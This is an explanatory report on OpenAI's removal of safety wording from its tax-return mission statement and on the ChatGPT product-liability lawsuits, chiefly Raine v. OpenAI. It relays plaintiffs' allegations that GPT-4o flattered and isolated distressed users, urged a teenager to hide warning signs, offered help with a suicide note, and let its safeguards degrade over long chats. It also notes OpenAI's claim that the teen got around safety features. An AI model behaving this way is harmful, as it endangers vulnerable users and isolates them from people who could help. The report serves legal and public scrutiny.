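# The product-safety lawsuits OpenAI faced when "safely" left its mission statement

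## What OpenAI changed, and which lawsuits were pending

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in 2015, and a nonprofit still appoints the board of the business. That nonprofit is a charity under US tax law, so it files a public return each year with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), called Form 990, that includes its mission statement. In the returns for 2022 and 2023, OpenAI wrote that it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity". The mission statement in the return for 2024 omits the word "safely" and every other reference to safety.

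News that OpenAI had dropped "safely" from its mission statement spread in February 2026. By then families and users had more than a dozen lawsuits pending against the company, blaming ChatGPT for suicides, a killing and psychotic breakdowns. The suits rest largely on product liability, the law that decides when a manufacturer must pay for harm its products do. The legal connection between the wording change and the lawsuits is unclear, although commentators linked them at once. A mission statement is neither a warranty nor a safety standard, and a company can owe its customers a safe product whether or not its tax return uses the word "safe".

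### Two tax returns, a year apart

OpenAI's mission statement went from two long sentences in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 to one short sentence in its return for 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed both returns.

| Subject | Return for 2023 | Return for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "to build general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) that safely benefits humanity" | "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |
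| Money | "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | No wording |
| Products | "to develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | No wording |
| Who benefits | Benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible" | "all of humanity" |
| Date of Altman's signature | 13 November 2024 | 17 November 2025 |

Besides the word "safely," OpenAI removed the promise to deploy safe technology and the clause about financial return. The remaining sentence is, on its face, about artificial general intelligence (AGI) rather than a chatbot. OpenAI uses the term AGI for highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people.

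The 2024 return still includes the old phrase a little below the mission box, where it no longer appears. In the section where charities describe their accomplishments, OpenAI said it formed a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 because it recognised the importance of AI that "safely benefits humanity". Anyone trying to purge safety language from the return would surely have caught that, so a purge is unlikely. This doesn't explain why the person who filled in the mission box chose the shorter text.

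The return covers 2024, but Altman signed it in late 2025, a few weeks after OpenAI completed a restructuring in October. The old nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit as well as shareholders' interests). The return uses the nonprofit's new name, so the wording could describe the charity as it stood in 2024 or as it emerged from the restructuring.

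OpenAI released GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model that most of the plaintiffs call defective, in May 2024. Six months later Altman signed a return that still included "safely", and that remained the latest statement on file until November 2025. The lawyers who brought the eight earliest suits dated all the deaths and injuries to April 2025 or later, and they filed all eight complaints before Altman signed the new return. (A complaint opens a lawsuit with allegations that the other side can dispute and a court has yet to test.) So none of those complaints, as first filed, could have mentioned the deletion, and the deaths and injuries they describe happened while the old wording was in place.

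OpenAI, Inc., the charity that files the return, does not sell ChatGPT. In 2024 it had one employee and spent about $7.8 million, nearly all of it on grants. But OpenAI also wrote in the return that each of the charity's related organisations is "legally bound" to pursue its mission, and the charity is a defendant in the product-safety suits alongside the operating companies and Altman. The mission statement in the return therefore comes from a defendant, though the one furthest from the product.

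### Nine returns, six wordings

The nonprofit has filed nine of these returns, for 2016 to 2024, and ProPublica archives them publicly on its *Openai Inc* page. In February 2026, the programmer Simon Willison copied the mission text from each return into software that tracks edits, so that every change appeared as a separate revision. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) describes the process. Ten days later, Fortune published a similar year-by-year list in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026).

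In 2016 OpenAI's goal was to "advance digital intelligence in the way that is most likely to benefit humanity". It wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology", and said it had no need for financial return and hoped to share its plans and capabilities openly. It first removed the language about openness, in its tax return for 2018. The edits for 2020 were small ("humanity as a whole" became "humanity").

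OpenAI made the larger rewrite in its return for 2021. "Digital intelligence" became "general-purpose artificial intelligence", and "most likely to benefit" became "benefits". Instead of saying it would help the world build safe AI, OpenAI said it would develop and deploy safe AI itself. In the return for 2022, it added "safely" before "benefits humanity". It left the text unchanged for 2023 and replaced all of it for 2024.

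"Safely" appeared in only two of OpenAI's eight earlier IRS filings, those for 2022 and 2023. Gioino wrote that it had appeared in all of them, but her own list shows otherwise. (The list also has six wordings, and so five changes, not the six in the headline.) All eight earlier filings did include the phrase "safe AI technology". The new filing dropped both that phrase and "safely", which OpenAI had used for only two years, so its mission statement had no safety wording for the first time.

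OpenAI also dropped the phrase "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology", which looks more useful for a product-safety case than "safely", the word the press focused on. It describes something a company does with a product, whereas "safely benefits humanity" is so broad that it is hard to say what would breach it. The dropped phrase appeared in OpenAI's returns for 2021, 2022 and 2023, the years just before GPT-4o.

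Willison thought the box had "actual legal weight" because the IRS can use it to judge whether a nonprofit is sticking to its mission and still deserves its tax exemption. That is a fair point about tax law, but what the charity owes the tax authorities doesn't give a ChatGPT user a legal claim.

### The February reports and OpenAI's answer

The return became public in November 2025 and drew little notice for almost three months. Willison posted his comparison on 13 February 2026. The most widely circulated account was by Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who studies nonprofit accountability. He wrote in *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* that he had noticed the change while reviewing the latest return, and that hardly anyone outside specialist outlets had reported it. His article first ran in The Conversation, which allows republication.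 An Indian news agency picked it up, and The Week ran it on 15 February as *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* (2026). Gioino's piece in Fortune followed on 23 February and relied heavily on Ebrahim.

Ebrahim read the change as a signal that OpenAI was "making its profits a higher priority than the safety of its products", because the financial-return clause had disappeared together with the safety wording, just as OpenAI became a more conventional business. He acknowledged that OpenAI still talks about safety when it discusses its mission, and quoted its website on advancing AI's "capability, safety, and positive impact in the world".

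Gioino gave OpenAI's answer as "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". OpenAI wrote this before these reports, in a post of 27 December 2024 arguing for its coming restructuring (OpenAI, 2024), nearly eleven months before Altman signed the return in question. OpenAI was defending an earlier rewording, which it dated to 2019, when it set up its first for-profit arm. By its own account, it "rephrased" its mission at that time to the short AGI sentence and planned to achieve it "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI". Neither Ebrahim's article nor Gioino's contains a newer comment from OpenAI on the tax form.

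Still, the old post supplies most of a defence, because it shows that the short sentence was not new. It is even older than OpenAI remembered. The same sentence opens the Charter, a statement of principles on OpenAI's website, and The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) covered the Charter on 10 April 2018. Eight days later, Clark (2018) also used the words "benefits all of humanity" in written testimony to Congress on OpenAI's behalf. So for years OpenAI had one mission sentence for the public and another for the IRS, until its return for 2024 brought the IRS version into line with the public one.

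In the sentence after the Charter's opening, OpenAI wrote that it would try to build "safe and beneficial AGI". Under the heading "Long-term safety", it committed to research on making AGI safe. It also promised to stop competing with a rival project and start helping it if that project shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to AGI first. When the restructuring closed in October 2025, OpenAI's chair, Taylor, also listed "building safe and aligned systems" among the aims of the foundation and the company in *Built to benefit everyone*.

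Harmonising the two texts is a plausible reason for the edit, probably more plausible than a decision to announce in a tax form that safety had stopped mattering, but it explains why OpenAI added the new sentence better than why it removed the others. OpenAI kept the longer wording in its returns for 2018 through 2023, although the Charter was already public in those years, and twice revised it to add safety language. It then switched to the Charter's wording in the first return it signed after the restructuring. Whoever copied the Charter's first sentence could also have copied the second, which would have kept the word "safe".

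Nearly all of this language is about AGI. The Charter's safety section concerns a race to build systems more capable than people, whereas the plaintiffs suing OpenAI complain about a chatbot that they say flattered and isolated people in distress. A company could keep every promise in the Charter and still sell a defective chatbot, or break those promises without selling one.

### The lawsuits on file in mid-February 2026

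Ebrahim wrote that OpenAI was facing several lawsuits over the safety of its products, "making this change newsworthy". That judgement is hard to fault, since readers will want to know that a company accused of releasing a dangerous product has stopped listing safety in its statement of purpose. But the change supports only a weak inference about the suits themselves, because a form signed in November 2025 is poor evidence of what anyone at OpenAI was thinking when they designed GPT-4o in or before the spring of 2024.

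The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, provides the most reliable list of the suits. In it, Judge Stephen M. Murphy grouped twelve California state lawsuits for joint handling as JCCP 5431, the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". A thirteenth suit was pending in federal court. The list below covers all thirteen, and every entry under "harm alleged" is the plaintiffs' version.

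| Lawsuit | Filing date | Court | Harm alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | 26 August 2025 | San Francisco Superior Court | Suicide of Adam Raine, 16 |
| *Shamblin v. OpenAI* | 6 November 2025 | Los Angeles Superior Court | Suicide of Zane Shamblin, 23 |
| *Lacey v. OpenAI* | 6 November 2025 | San Francisco Superior Court | Suicide of Amaurie Lacey, 17 |
| *Enneking v. OpenAI* | 6 November 2025 | San Francisco Superior Court | Suicide of Joshua Enneking, 26 |
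| *Fox v. OpenAI* | 6 November 2025 | Los Angeles Superior Court | Delusions and suicide of Joseph Ceccanti, 48 |
| *Madden v. OpenAI* | 6 November 2025 | Los Angeles Superior Court | Delusions and suicidal thoughts of Hannah Madden, 32 |
| *Brooks v. OpenAI* | 6 November 2025 | Los Angeles Superior Court | Delusions of Allan Brooks, 48 |
| *Irwin v. OpenAI* | 6 November 2025 | San Francisco Superior Court | Delusions and suicidal thoughts of Jacob Irwin, 30 |
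| *First County Bank v. OpenAI* | December 2025 | San Francisco Superior Court | Killing of Suzanne Adams by her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg |
| Suit by Soelberg's estate | 29 December 2025 | US District Court, Northern District of California | Soelberg's killing of his mother, and his suicide |
| *Gray v. OpenAI* | 12 January 2026 | Los Angeles Superior Court | Suicide of Austin Gordon, 40 |
| *DeCruise v. OpenAI* | Late January 2026 | San Diego Superior Court | Psychosis of Darian DeCruise, a college student |
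| *Jacquez v. OpenAI* | January 2026 | Alameda Superior Court | Psychosis and repeated hospitalisation of John Jacquez, 34 |

*Raine* was the first suit against OpenAI over a death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the parents claimed wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project jointly filed the next seven suits on a single day. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", meaning it agreed with and flattered its users to a harmful degree (Fortune, 2025).

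Two of the suits concern the same murder-suicide in Connecticut. Dataconomy's *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT drove man to murder his mother and kill himself* (2025) covers the suit by the mother's estate, which is in state court. The son's estate sued about two weeks later. Hagens Berman's *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut* (2026), a press release from that estate's lawyers, and Kang's *OpenAI Sued Again Over ChatGPT's Role In Murder-Suicide* (2026) both place the second suit in federal court. Reports sometimes conflate the two suits. One difference, noted in Benesch's *AI Reporter* (2026), is that the mother's estate also sued Microsoft.

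Three more plaintiffs sued in January. Austin Gordon's mother filed the *Gray* complaint on Monday 12 January, according to Clough (2026) in *OpenAI Chatbot Coached Man To Suicide, Calif. Suit Claims*. John Jacquez, who had managed a mental illness for years before his breakdown, told Dupré in *Man Who Had Managed Mental Illness Effectively for Years* that he hoped his suit would get GPT-4o taken off the market. Ars Technica's *Lawsuit* reports that Darian DeCruise, a student at Morehouse College, had used ChatGPT for athletic coaching and daily scripture before problems began in April 2025.

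OpenAI disputes that its product caused these harms, at least where it has answered in detail. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that in *Raine* the company told the court that the full chat history shows the death "was not caused by ChatGPT", and that the chatbot had directed the boy to seek help more than 100 times. After the *Gray* filing, a spokesperson called the death "a very tragic situation" in CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges*. The spokesperson said the company was reviewing the filing and had kept improving how ChatGPT recognises distress and directs people to real-world support. Dataconomy adds that OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on this.

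Published counts of the suits vary, mostly because the list kept growing. The plaintiffs' petition for coordination, from mid-November 2025, covered eight. Notices of four more reached the court in January, bringing the total to the twelve in Murphy's order. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, gives the same figure. *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), in the legal newspaper Daily Journal, put the number at 13, but it was reporting on the 30 January hearing, before the written order existed.

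The extra case is almost certainly *Knowlton v. OpenAI*. The petitioners had included it in a spreadsheet they emailed to the court, but Murphy left it out because he had seen no sign of proper notice. He said the judge who would run the coordinated proceeding could take up the matter. Adding the federal suit to the twelve also gives 13, but that is a coincidence.

The lower figures seem to date from January. After Gordon's mother sued, at least ten suits were on file in the state courts. Ars Technica described DeCruise's suit as the eleventh, which fits that count if he filed before Jacquez. The court received their notices in that order.

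### What the plaintiffs claim, in legal terms

The petition sets out the claims in the first eight suits, which hardly differ. It is clear enough on the legal theories, but it needs to be read with some caution. The Volokh Conspiracy calls it a "partisan presentation", as any such motion is, and it appears to have been written in haste. The lawyers gave Joshua Enneking's age as 32 in one place and 26 in another, and listed wrongful death among the claims of two plaintiffs who are alive.

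All eight lawsuits include a claim of strict product liability, under which a maker must pay for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless. The plaintiffs still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

A design defect is a flaw in a product's design that every unit shares, unlike an error in making a single unit. A California jury can find a design defect if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the risks of the design outweighed its benefits. The plaintiffs object to features such as ChatGPT's memory of intimate personal details, its human-like manner, its sycophancy and its tendency to prolong conversations. They say OpenAI chose these features and that the features made people dependent on the chatbot.

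Failure to warn is a separate theory, under which a maker is at fault for not telling users about dangers it knew of or could have known of, even if the product's design is sound. Jacquez, for example, told Dupré that he had seen no warning about mental health and would never have used ChatGPT if he had seen one.

Negligence, unlike strict liability, depends on the company's conduct. It means causing harm by failing to take the care a reasonable company would take, so testing, internal warnings and the speed of a launch are all relevant. In four of the suits, the plaintiffs also claim negligence *per se*, in which breaking a protective statute serves as proof of carelessness. The plaintiffs in all four cite California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and those in *Shamblin* also cite the manslaughter law. This is why press reports mention "assisted suicide" and "involuntary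 manslaughter", but nobody had charged OpenAI with a crime in these cases. The plaintiffs were using criminal statutes to set the standard of care in a civil suit.

The eight also invoke California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Private plaintiffs cannot win damages under it, but a court can order a company to change its practices or give money back. The Tech Justice Law Project describes the *Enneking* suit as seeking both such an order and damages, which would come from the other claims. A company's public statements come up more naturally under the UCL than under the other theories so far, because a practice can be fraudulent under the UCL if it is likely to deceive the public.

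In February 2026, it was still unclear how any of this applied to a chatbot. McGuireWoods' *Product Liability & Mass Tort Monitor* (2025), a law firm's newsletter, put *Shamblin* among cases with "novel legal claims" and advised technology developers to watch how the courts handled them. Meanwhile, Murphy's order had paused the twelve state suits until a judge was in place to manage them.

Finally, a jury can award punitive damages to punish a defendant, on top of the money that compensates the victim. In California, the plaintiff must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard than the "more likely than not" that governs the rest of a civil case. Malice includes despicable conduct by a defendant who knowingly and wilfully disregarded other people's safety, even without wishing to hurt anyone. A jury that reaches this question therefore has to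 decide what the company's leaders knew about the danger and how much they cared.

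## Raine v. OpenAI: the death of a sixteen-year-old

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI on 26 August. Their lawsuit was the first over a death that the company answered in court.

The Raines changed their case eight weeks after filing it. The original *Complaint* (2025), filed in August, opened with GPT-4o's emotionally engaging features and its hurried launch. Edelson, Wade-Scott, Scharg and colleagues' *First Amended Complaint* (2025), dated 22 October, added the allegation that OpenAI had deliberately removed a rule that would have protected Adam. The original had described the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, as "designed to prevent the very harm that killed Adam Raine". The lawyers cut those words in October, presumably because they now blamed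 the Model Spec for part of that harm.

The account below is the Raines' version. It rests on chat excerpts that their lawyers selected, and no jury has weighed it.

### Seven months of conversations

Adam started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for schoolwork. He asked about geometry, chemistry and Spanish verbs, and in October about California's driving rules, because he wanted a licence. He was thinking of becoming a doctor. Late that autumn he began to write about himself. He felt lonely and numb, and his dog and his grandmother had died recently. ChatGPT's replies were sympathetic and ended in more questions. The Raines object that none of these early replies suggested he talk to a professional.

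In December he told ChatGPT that he found it calming to know suicide was possible. It acknowledged his distress, then described the thought as an "escape hatch" in which many anxious people find comfort. From January, the Raines allege, the chatbot answered his questions about methods. By March he was spending nearly four hours a day on it. The conversations continued after he uploaded photographs of injuries from suicide attempts in March and again in early April.

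Some of ChatGPT's replies seem to have drawn him away from the people around him. When he said that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT replied that his brother knew only the version of him that he let others see, whereas it had "seen it all". When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign in his room so that someone would try to stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to leave it.

Five days before his death, Adam wrote that he did not want his parents to think they had done something wrong. ChatGPT replied that he did not owe them his survival and offered to help him write a note. In the early hours of 11 April he stated his intention, and the Raines allege that the chatbot gave him technical help. Its last message also asked him to talk "before you lean into anything final". The Raines see this as another attempt to keep him engaged, though OpenAI could fairly call it an attempt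 to hold him back. His parents learned of the conversations only when they searched his devices after his death.

### Three versions of a rule

The most important addition to the amended complaint is a history of OpenAI's instructions to ChatGPT about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI wrote three versions of the instructions in under three years.

| In force from | Where OpenAI placed self-harm | What it instructed ChatGPT to do |
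|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | In a list of "inappropriate content", with hate, harassment and malware | Refuse, with a line such as "I can't answer that" |
| 8 May 2024 (first Model Spec) | In guidance on mental health | Let users "feel heard and understood", encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources, but not "change or quit the conversation" |
| 12 February 2025 (revised Model Spec) | Under "Take extra care in risky situations", outside the list of disallowed content | "Try to prevent imminent real-world harm", show empathy, gently suggest support, and "never change or quit the conversation" |

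The Raines argue that OpenAI gave up a clear refusal because refusals interrupt conversations and it wanted people to keep talking. The timing supports their argument, since OpenAI published the first Model Spec five days before it launched GPT-4o, and the revision came two months before Adam died. They also allege that his use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, with ten times as many messages containing self-harm language. Elsewhere they put the peak above 650 messages a day. One would expect this increase if the revision harmed him, but also if his condition was getting worse for any other reason, and a single user's history isn't enough to tell which happened.

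The 2022 rule may have prohibited less than the Raines claim. They read it as a ban on "any discussion" of suicide, but OpenAI defined the forbidden material as content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, and a teenager who writes that life feels meaningless is not asking for that. On the narrower reading, OpenAI's 2024 guidance addressed a situation the old rule had never clearly covered and did not abolish a blanket ban. This matters less for the worst of the alleged replies, since instructions and encouragement would have broken the old rule on either reading.

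ChatGPT's alleged responses to Adam would have broken the new rules as well. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT "must not encourage or enable self-harm", as the Raines acknowledge. OpenAI can therefore deny that it designed ChatGPT to do what it allegedly did to Adam. The Raines respond that the instructions conflicted. OpenAI required the model to stay in the conversation whatever happened and also to avoid making things worse, and they say that over thousands of messages the model followed the first requirement at the expense of the second. That's a plausible account of how a language model could go wrong, but proving it will take expert evidence about how strongly a written rule shapes what GPT-4o produces.

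The Raines' lawyers need to resolve some inconsistencies before a trial. They usually date the end of the refusal rule to May 2024, but in the design-defect claim they date it to February 2025. This matters because Adam became a regular user in September 2024, when the rule had been gone for four months by the first date but was still in force by the second. In a passage about the rushed launch, they also write that the Model Spec "commanded ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests", which is hard to reconcile with their allegation that OpenAI had just removed the refusal.

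### The 377 flagged messages

OpenAI runs moderation software on ChatGPT conversations that estimates how likely each message is to involve self-harm, violence or sexual content. According to the Raines, the software flagged 377 messages in Adam's conversations for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to over 20 a week by April. Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times. Yet OpenAI never ended a conversation, notified his parents or insisted that he speak to a person.

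If the figures hold up, they are bad for OpenAI, because a company that has measured a danger can't easily call it unforeseeable. But the software gave the last photograph Adam uploaded a self-harm score of zero, so it failed when intervention was most urgent. And when the lawyers discuss whole conversations rather than single messages, they describe what an analysis "would have revealed". This alleges that OpenAI could have known, which is enough for negligence but weaker than alleging that it did know.

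The Raines draw a comparison with copyright. ChatGPT refuses to supply the full text of a recent book, and they say it also ends the conversation, but their examples support only the refusal. When Adam asked for a picture of a famous person, ChatGPT declined and then offered to help with something else. OpenAI could evidently make the model refuse a whole category of request, but the Raines have shown less to support their claim that the company already had a working mechanism for ending conversations.

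### One week of testing, and the wrong kind of test

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The Raines allege that Altman had planned to launch it later in the year but moved the date forward when he learned that Google would present its new Gemini model on 14 May. They allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch a day before Google, and that Altman personally overruled staff who asked for more time for red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour.

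The lawyers take much of this from press reports and remarks by people at OpenAI. One employee said the company "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". The preparedness team, which checks new models for catastrophic risks, admitted that the process was "squeezed". Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, resigned the day after the launch. Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on the dangers of far more powerful AI, resigned within days and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

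Much of this evidence concerns catastrophic risks, which both the preparedness team and Leike's team worked on. Neither team was responsible for finding out how GPT-4o would respond to a lonely teenager over several months. A jury could still infer that OpenAI generally put launch dates ahead of testing. But to connect the short review to Adam's death, the Raines need to show that a longer one would have found the problem.

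The Raines' best evidence on testing comes from OpenAI's own GPT-5 System Card, an August 2025 report on the safety tests of its next major model that also included scores for GPT-4o. They infer from it that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o with single prompts, in which the model answered one harmful question at a time. GPT-4o scored 100% under that method in the category for self-harm instructions, but 73.5% when OpenAI tested it over several turns of conversation.

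If the inference is right, the length of the review was probably not the main problem, since another three months of testing with single questions would presumably have produced another 100%. The drop therefore supports the claim about a rushed week less than it supports the simpler claim that OpenAI built a product for long conversations and tested it on short ones.

The 73.5% score comes from conversations that OpenAI assembled for testing, so it does not mean that a quarter of real conversations about self-harm went wrong. OpenAI also ran the test after Adam died, publishing the score four months after his death, so it cannot show what the company knew while he was using ChatGPT.

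The Raines have better evidence of what OpenAI knew. In a blog post on the day they sued, OpenAI wrote that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards could be less reliable in long conversations, where parts of the model's safety training "may degrade". For example, a chatbot might correctly mention a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks the rules. OpenAI did not say when it had learned this, and the Raines' lawyers leave open whether it was during the shortened testing or in the months after launch. Either would probably be enough for a failure-to-warn claim, as long as OpenAI knew, or could have known, early enough to tell users before April 2025.

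### Was the design defective?

The Raines rely on both of California's tests for a design defect. They must first establish that ChatGPT is a product, which they assert in a single sentence. That question is for the coordinated proceeding to decide.

Under the consumer-expectation test, the Raines argue that nobody would expect a chatbot to become a child's confidant and then supply instructions and encouragement for suicide, or expect its safety features to wear off during normal use. Few jurors seem likely to disagree with the first claim.

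OpenAI's better argument is that the test shouldn't apply. California courts use it when people can judge a product's safety from everyday experience, and leave complicated technical trade-offs to the risk-benefit test. Much may depend on whether the judge sees the case as a technical question about how a language model should handle distress over thousands of messages, or as an everyday question about whether it should give a 16-year-old instructions for suicide.

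In the risk-benefit test, jurors consider how serious and likely the harm was, and whether a safer design was feasible at a reasonable cost. Unusually, once the plaintiffs show that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

The Raines argue that a safer design would have kept the old refusal rule and automatically ended dangerous conversations. They call this design feasible because OpenAI had used the refusal rule for nearly two years. They also blame GPT-4o's engaging features, including a memory that OpenAI switched on by default. The Decoder reports that an OpenAI developer has since described GPT-4o as "insufficiently aligned". A plaintiff's lawyer would want to quote that phrase to a jury, but it is too vague to identify a particular defect.

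OpenAI has a serious reason for preferring conversation to refusal. Before the suit, a member of its safety team told the New York Times that the company had trained ChatGPT not to cut off users who mention suicide, because users find being cut off jarring. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the model was supposed to keep talking while directing them to resources such as helplines. For someone with nobody else to talk to, this may well be safer than a refusal.

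In an open letter of September 2025, the clinicians whom the Raines cite proposed that ChatGPT respond to any expression of suicidal thoughts with more than a bare refusal. An immediate message would state that ChatGPT is not human and cannot provide the support the user needs, and would direct the user to someone they trust or, in the United States, to the 988 crisis line.

Much will therefore depend on what the jury compares GPT-4o with. OpenAI can point to real benefits if the alternative is a chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide. Its argument is much weaker if the alternative is one that listens, withholds instructions, never advises secrecy and insists on human help once the warning signs accumulate, because the features that distinguish GPT-4o from that chatbot have no obvious benefit to a suicidal user. The Raines would do well to argue for the second comparison, although their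 amended complaint relies heavily on the first.

### The other six causes of action

The Raines' second strict-liability claim is for failure to warn. They say OpenAI should have disclosed the risk of emotional dependence, the limits of its safety features and the special danger to minors. They argue that a warning would have allowed them to monitor Adam's use or prevent it. This is one of their more promising claims because OpenAI's blog post describes a weakness that ordinary users were unlikely to discover themselves. Causation is the difficult part, since the Raines would have to persuade a jury that they would have seen a warning and acted on it.

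The Raines bring both theories again as negligence claims, one for the design and one for the missing warnings. The short review, the rule changes and the flagged messages are directly relevant to these claims. The Raines argue that a reasonable company would have tested more thoroughly, put hard stops on conversations about suicide and checked users' ages. On warnings, they quote Altman's remark that teenagers use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach", and his admission that "we haven't figured that out yet". In both claims, they also allege that OpenAI acted with malice and oppression by consciously disregarding the safety of vulnerable minors, and they demand punitive damages on that basis.

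The fifth claim, under California's Unfair Competition Law, is against the OpenAI companies but not Altman. The Raines argue that the company's practices were unlawful under the state's ban on encouraging suicide and its licensing rules for psychotherapy. They also call the practices unfair, because state policy generally favors involving a parent before a minor receives counselling, and fraudulent, because OpenAI marketed GPT-4o as safe while allegedly knowing that its safeguards routinely failed.

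Under the UCL, the Raines seek little money, only a refund of the monthly subscription Adam had paid since at least January 2025. Their larger demand is an injunction requiring age verification, refusals that users cannot get around, an automatic end to conversations about suicide methods, reports to parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. They also want OpenAI to delete models built from conversations with Adam and other minors that took place without appropriate safeguards.

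OpenAI has since done a little of this without a court order. It introduced parental controls in September 2025, and OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes safety notifications that parents receive through them. In their amended complaint, the Raines dismissed the controls as cosmetic because parents have to find them and turn them on, and because OpenAI had not brought back the refusal rule.

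The last two causes of action, wrongful death and a survival action, determine who can recover for what. In the wrongful-death claim, the parents sue for their own losses, including Adam's companionship and the cost of his funeral. In the survival action, they bring the claims Adam could have brought had he lived, which cover his suffering before he died and allow punitive damages. Neither adds a new theory of what OpenAI did wrong, so both depend on the earlier claims.

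### The "core safety mission"

When the Raines sued in August 2025, their lawyers described OpenAI, Inc. as "the parent entity that established the core safety mission it ultimately betrayed", and they kept the phrase in paragraph 25 of their October filing. The third part of their factual account is headed "OpenAI Abandoned Its Safety Mission to Win the AI Race". The Raines sued before Altman signed the new tax return, so their claim that OpenAI had abandoned a promise of safety did not come from the deletion of "safely".

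The lawyers also didn't quote the tax return. To show what the mission was, they quote OpenAI's "charter" in paragraph 91: AI that "benefits all of humanity", and a company whose "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". (They associate the charter with OpenAI's founding in 2015, although OpenAI published it in 2018.) The first phrase, which OpenAI later copied into its Form 990, contains no safety wording. The Raines were therefore already relying on the short version of the mission, and the deletion removed nothing they had cited. The promise in the return then on file to "responsibly deploy safe AI technology" would have been more useful to them.

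In the lawyers' chronology, the betrayal was also complete well before 2025. They date the change to 2019, when OpenAI set up a capped-profit business to secure a large investment from Microsoft. Then, in November 2023, the board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid", and he returned five days later to a new board that, they allege, he had chosen himself. They present the launch of GPT-4o as the first big test of the new arrangement. Their account describes a change in priorities and has little to do with the wording of the mission.

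The mission helps the Raines explain why OpenAI, Inc. is a defendant. The nonprofit doesn't sell ChatGPT, so they need another connection between it and Adam's death. In paragraph 19, they say it was responsible for the safety mission and published the Model Spec. The Model Spec is by far the better connection because it contains instructions for the product.

None of the seven causes of action depends on the mission. The lawyers bring it into the claims only through the standard sentence that incorporates all the earlier allegations into each one. If a judge struck paragraphs 90 to 92, the Raines would still have the same defective design, missing warnings and careless launch to prove.

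The mission could still help the Raines in two ways. It could support the fraud branch of their UCL claim, which concerns what OpenAI told the public, though there they rely on the marketing of GPT-4o and its safety features, which a parent is much more likely to have seen than a charter. It could also support punitive damages, because a company that has called safety its purpose may find it harder to argue that it never considered the danger. Both uses assume that a judge would let the jury hear about the mission.

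### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI first responded in August 2025, when it expressed sympathy and told Bloomberg Law that it was reviewing the filing. It answered in court on 25 November, denying that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death.

OpenAI's main argument concerns Adam's life outside ChatGPT. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that, according to the filing, Adam told ChatGPT he had shown several significant risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, "for several years before he ever used ChatGPT". The filing says he also told it that he had repeatedly turned to people he trusted in the weeks and days before his death, and that they had ignored him. OpenAI says ChatGPT referred Adam to help 100 or more times over roughly nine months of use, according to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*.

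OpenAI also argued that Adam had broken its terms of use. Users under 18 need a parent's or guardian's consent, and TechSpot reports that the terms forbid asking ChatGPT for advice about suicide or self-harm. Users also agree not to rely on its output "as a sole source of truth or factual information". OpenAI said Adam had also bypassed its safety features, which the terms prohibit. *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* quotes the filing, in which the company argued that if anything about ChatGPT did contribute to his death, the cause was Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use".

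In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), posted the same day, OpenAI explained why it had raised such painful material. It wrote that the original complaint contained "selective portions of his chats that require more context", and that it had a duty to answer specific and serious allegations. It said it had limited what it quoted in public and had given the court the transcripts under seal.

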